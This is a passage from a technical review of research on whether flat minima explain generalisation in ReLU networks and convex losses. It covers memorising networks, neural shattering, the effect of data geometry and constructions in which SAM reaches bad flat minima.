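to the trace for each example x that activates it, averaged over the training set. Here h is the unit's output. Without a bias, the boundary between a unit's active and inactive inputs is a plane through the origin. When there are many more examples than inputs, no such plane leaves nearly all of them on the inactive side. Every unit is therefore active on many examples, so a low trace requires the products |v|·‖u‖ to be small. Networks in which these products have a small sum can represent only fairly simple functions.

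### How one bias per unit changes the answer

With biases, a hidden unit can respond to a single training example. For example xᵢ, take the unit

max(0, xᵢ·x − d + 1)

The unit outputs 1 on xᵢ. Any other input differs from xᵢ in at least one sign, so xᵢ·x is at most d − 2 and the unit outputs 0. A network with one such unit per training example, each with the example's target as its outgoing weight, fits all the training data and outputs 0 on every other input.

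No solution has a lower trace than this memorising network. The bias changes the lower bound for each active unit to 2|v|h√(d + 1). On every example, the products |v|h must add up to at least 1 to produce a target of +1 or −1, so the trace is at least 2√(d + 1), which is 11.1 for d = 30. The memorising network reaches this bound once we rescale each unit to balance its two layers.

Four hidden units are enough to compute the correct product on every input. Each handles one combination of signs; one of them, for example, is max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). After the same balancing, this network's trace is also 11.1, so the trace can't distinguish a perfect solution from a useless one. The memorising network is even flatter by its largest eigenvalue, λmax, which is 0.11 with 100 examples, compared with roughly 1.5 for the four-unit network. Each memorised example has its own direction in weight space,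 so the curvatures add up in the trace but not in λmax.

Wen and colleagues prove that a flattest memorising network exists for any depth, as long as every training input is a corner of the smallest convex region containing them all. They also trained networks with SAM, using single-example batches, to see which solutions it reached:

| Network with one hidden layer | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM's solution generalise? |
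|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Biases and simplified batch normalisation | Yes, for suitable training sets | Yes |
| Biases and simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

The simplified batch normalisation divides each unit's output by its typical size over the training set, and its theorem covers solutions whose trace is close to the lowest possible. The simplified layer normalisation divides all hidden outputs on an example by their combined length. In the network with layer normalisation, SAM avoided the flattest solutions that generalise poorly, so low sharpness alone can't explain why it generalised.

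### Stable solutions in high dimensions

The memorising network needs one hidden unit per example, but a unit that responds to only a few examples causes much the same problem. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, study networks with one hidden ReLU layer, biases and squared error. They call a solution flat if λmax is at most 2/η, the stability limit for full-batch descent. Their main inequality is

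Σⱼ |vⱼ|·‖uⱼ‖·gⱼ ≤ λmax/2 − ½ + (R + 1)√(2L)

where L is the training loss and R is the largest length of an input. The factor gⱼ depends on which examples activate unit j, and includes the square of their share. On that account alone, a unit active on 1% of the examples counts 2,500 times less than one active on half of them. Low sharpness therefore hardly limits the weights of rarely active units.

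With inputs spread uniformly over a d-dimensional ball, a plane near the surface cuts off only a small cap. The number of separate caps grows exponentially with d, so a network can have many rarely active units with large weights. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering. They prove that the largest gap between training and test error among flat solutions

- shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/(2d + 2)), up to logarithmic factors, but
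- can't in general shrink faster than N^(−2/(d + 1)).

For solutions with small weights, such as those favoured by weight decay, the gap shrinks about as fast as N^(−1/4) in any dimension d. The lower bound for flat solutions shrinks more slowly once d exceeds 7. With d = 50, halving the gap takes about 47 million times as much data at the lower-bound rate, compared with 16 times for solutions with small weights.

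Flatness works much better when there is only one input variable. Liang and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Qiao's team that the squared error of stable solutions falls as N^(−4/5) on an interval strictly inside the range of the data. Over the full range, Liang and colleagues' own upper bound on the error is N^(−4/11), and no method can guarantee better than N^(−1/2) for this class of functions. The difference comes from the ends of the range, where few examples constrain the function.

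The lower bounds prove only that bad flat solutions exist, but the experiments show that training can reach them. The team fitted 2,048 hidden units to 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs. With a step size of η = 0.9, λmax stayed near 2/η and each unit was active on at most about 10% of the examples. The mean squared error was 1.105, close to the noise variance of 1. With weight decay and η = 0.01, it was 0.055. The paper calls these training errors, but they make sense only as errors against the noise-free function, because a network that fits noisy labels to within 0.055 would be overfitting. The two runs also used different step sizes, so weight decay may not explain the whole difference in error.

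### The geometry of the data

Real inputs rarely fill a high-dimensional ball evenly. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026) keep the same kind of network and definition of flatness but vary the input distribution. If the inputs lie in a mixture of m-dimensional balls inside a larger space, the gap shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/(2m + 4)), up to logarithmic factors. With m = 2, halving this bound takes 256 times as much data, whether the network has 10 inputs or 10,000.

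The guarantee gets weaker when inputs concentrate near the surface of a ball, where planes can separate them more easily. If the probability of lying within ε of the surface is proportional to ε^α, the lower bound on the gap is N^(−2α/(d − 1 + 2α)). For d = 10, halving this bound takes about 45 times as much data when α = 1, but about 7 × 10¹³ times as much when α = 0.1.

On the sphere itself, no guarantee remains. If all inputs are distinct points of length 1 and no label exceeds D in size, a network with at most N hidden units can fit any labels with

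λmax ≤ 1 + (D² + 2)/N

For 1,000 examples and D = 1, this is 1.003, so the solution is stable at step sizes up to about 1.99. The theorem constructs such a solution but doesn't prove that training reaches it. Removing the hidden biases restores a rate of about N^(−1/4) for inputs spread uniformly over the sphere, consistent with the role of biases in Wen's result.

These theorems assume squared error. With the logistic loss used for classification, a solution can be flat simply because its predictions are confident. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) proves that arbitrarily flat solutions exist for any labels, even with only one input variable. In the paper's experiments, gradient descent with a constant step size did not converge to these solutions, especially when there were many examples. Under some assumptions, flatness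 still guarantees generalisation in parts of the input range.

### Comparing the flattest rescaled copies

Rescaling a network can also make a bad solution flatter. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, exclude this effect by measuring the trace at the flattest rescaled copy of each network. Their inputs are Gaussian, and the target depends on only a few directions in input space (a multi-index model). The network has one hidden layer without biases and at least as many hidden units as examples, and the number of examples equals the input dimension (N = d).

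They first consider bad solutions whose hidden units point almost at right angles to the relevant directions. For ReLU units, even the flattest copy of such a solution has a trace at least about √N times the lowest possible order, so with 10,000 examples it is about 100 times as sharp. Their second theorem concerns solutions whose trace is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. If the target is a sum of functions of single directions, the excess test loss of such a solution is at most of order N^(−min(½, ε₁, ε₂)), where ε₁ and ε₂ describe how quickly the approximation error and the label noise shrink as N grows. The noise condition is strict, because with 2N hidden units the standard deviation of the noise must shrink faster than 1/N.

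Vardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems hold with high probability for one given network, not for all flattest networks at once. The difference matters when the number of examples N equals the input dimension d, because a plane through the origin can then separate any one example from all the others. A ReLU network can therefore memorise each example with its own hidden unit, even without biases. By the same calculation as before, this network has the lowest possible trace. Making each unit's input more negative on the other training examples changes neither the fit nor the trace, but can make the output on new inputs arbitrarily wrong. Wen's theorem for networks without biases excludes this case by requiring more examples than input dimensions.

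In its experiments, the team fixed the hidden units and solved for the flattest outgoing weights. When the target was a sum over five directions, flatter solutions had lower test loss. When the target had a single direction and the units were ReLUs, the relationship between flatness and test loss was poor. The paper gives no training method that provably reaches the flattest solutions.

### Bad flat minima in convex problems

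Flatness can fail to ensure generalization even without hidden units or rescaling. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, study smooth convex losses, for which every minimum is global. They use a very strict definition of flatness, which requires the loss to be exactly zero everywhere within a distance ρ of the minimum.

In their construction, each example is a string of 2^N random bits, and each bit determines whether the loss on that example depends on a particular weight. The loss always depends on one further weight. It equals ½(ℓ − ρ)² when ℓ, the length of the vector of weights it depends on, exceeds ρ, and zero otherwise.

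A given bit is 0 in all N training examples with probability 2^(−N). Since there are 2^N bits, the chance that at least one is 0 in all of them is about 63%. If such a bit exists, setting its weight to 1 and all other weights to 0 gives a training loss of zero, which stays zero after any move of length ρ. But the bit is 1 in half of all new examples, so the average test loss is ¼(1 − ρ)², or about 0.20 for ρ = 0.1, however large N is.

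Setting only the weight that always counts to ρ gives a sharp minimum instead, because any further increase raises the training loss. This minimum has zero test loss. Setting all weights to 0 gives a flat minimum that also has zero test loss, so this example shows only that a bad flat minimum exists.

A second construction shows that a method designed to find flat minima can reach a bad one. The method is gradient descent on the worst-case loss within a radius r, which SAM approximates. The construction contains T separate blocks of weights, one for each training step. At every step the worst-case perturbation lies in a new block, and the update moves the weights by about η(r − ρ) towards a bad minimum. These moves are at right angles, so after T steps their combined length is η(r − ρ)√T and the excess test loss is at least of order

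η²(r − ρ)²T

With a constant step size and r − ρ of order 1/√T, the training loss falls as 1/T and the method converges to a flat minimum, but the test loss can stay above a fixed constant. In this setting, ordinary gradient descent and SGD can achieve the best possible rate, 1/N.

Schliserman and colleagues prove that SAM itself can converge to a sharp minimum even when a flat one exists. SAM probes the loss only along the gradient, which is zero throughout a flat region, so it can't distinguish the centre of the region from the edge. In another of their constructions, with ρ = 0, SAM minimises the training loss but its excess test loss is at least of order η²r²T, which again can be a constant.

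These constructions are worst cases that use specially designed losses and particular step sizes and radii. For worst-case descent to fail, its search radius must be larger than the flat region, and it must make a particular choice among equally bad perturbations. Both algorithmic constructions also need 2^N · T weights, and it is an open problem whether far fewer would be enough. With N = 100 training examples, a single block has more than 10³⁰ weights.
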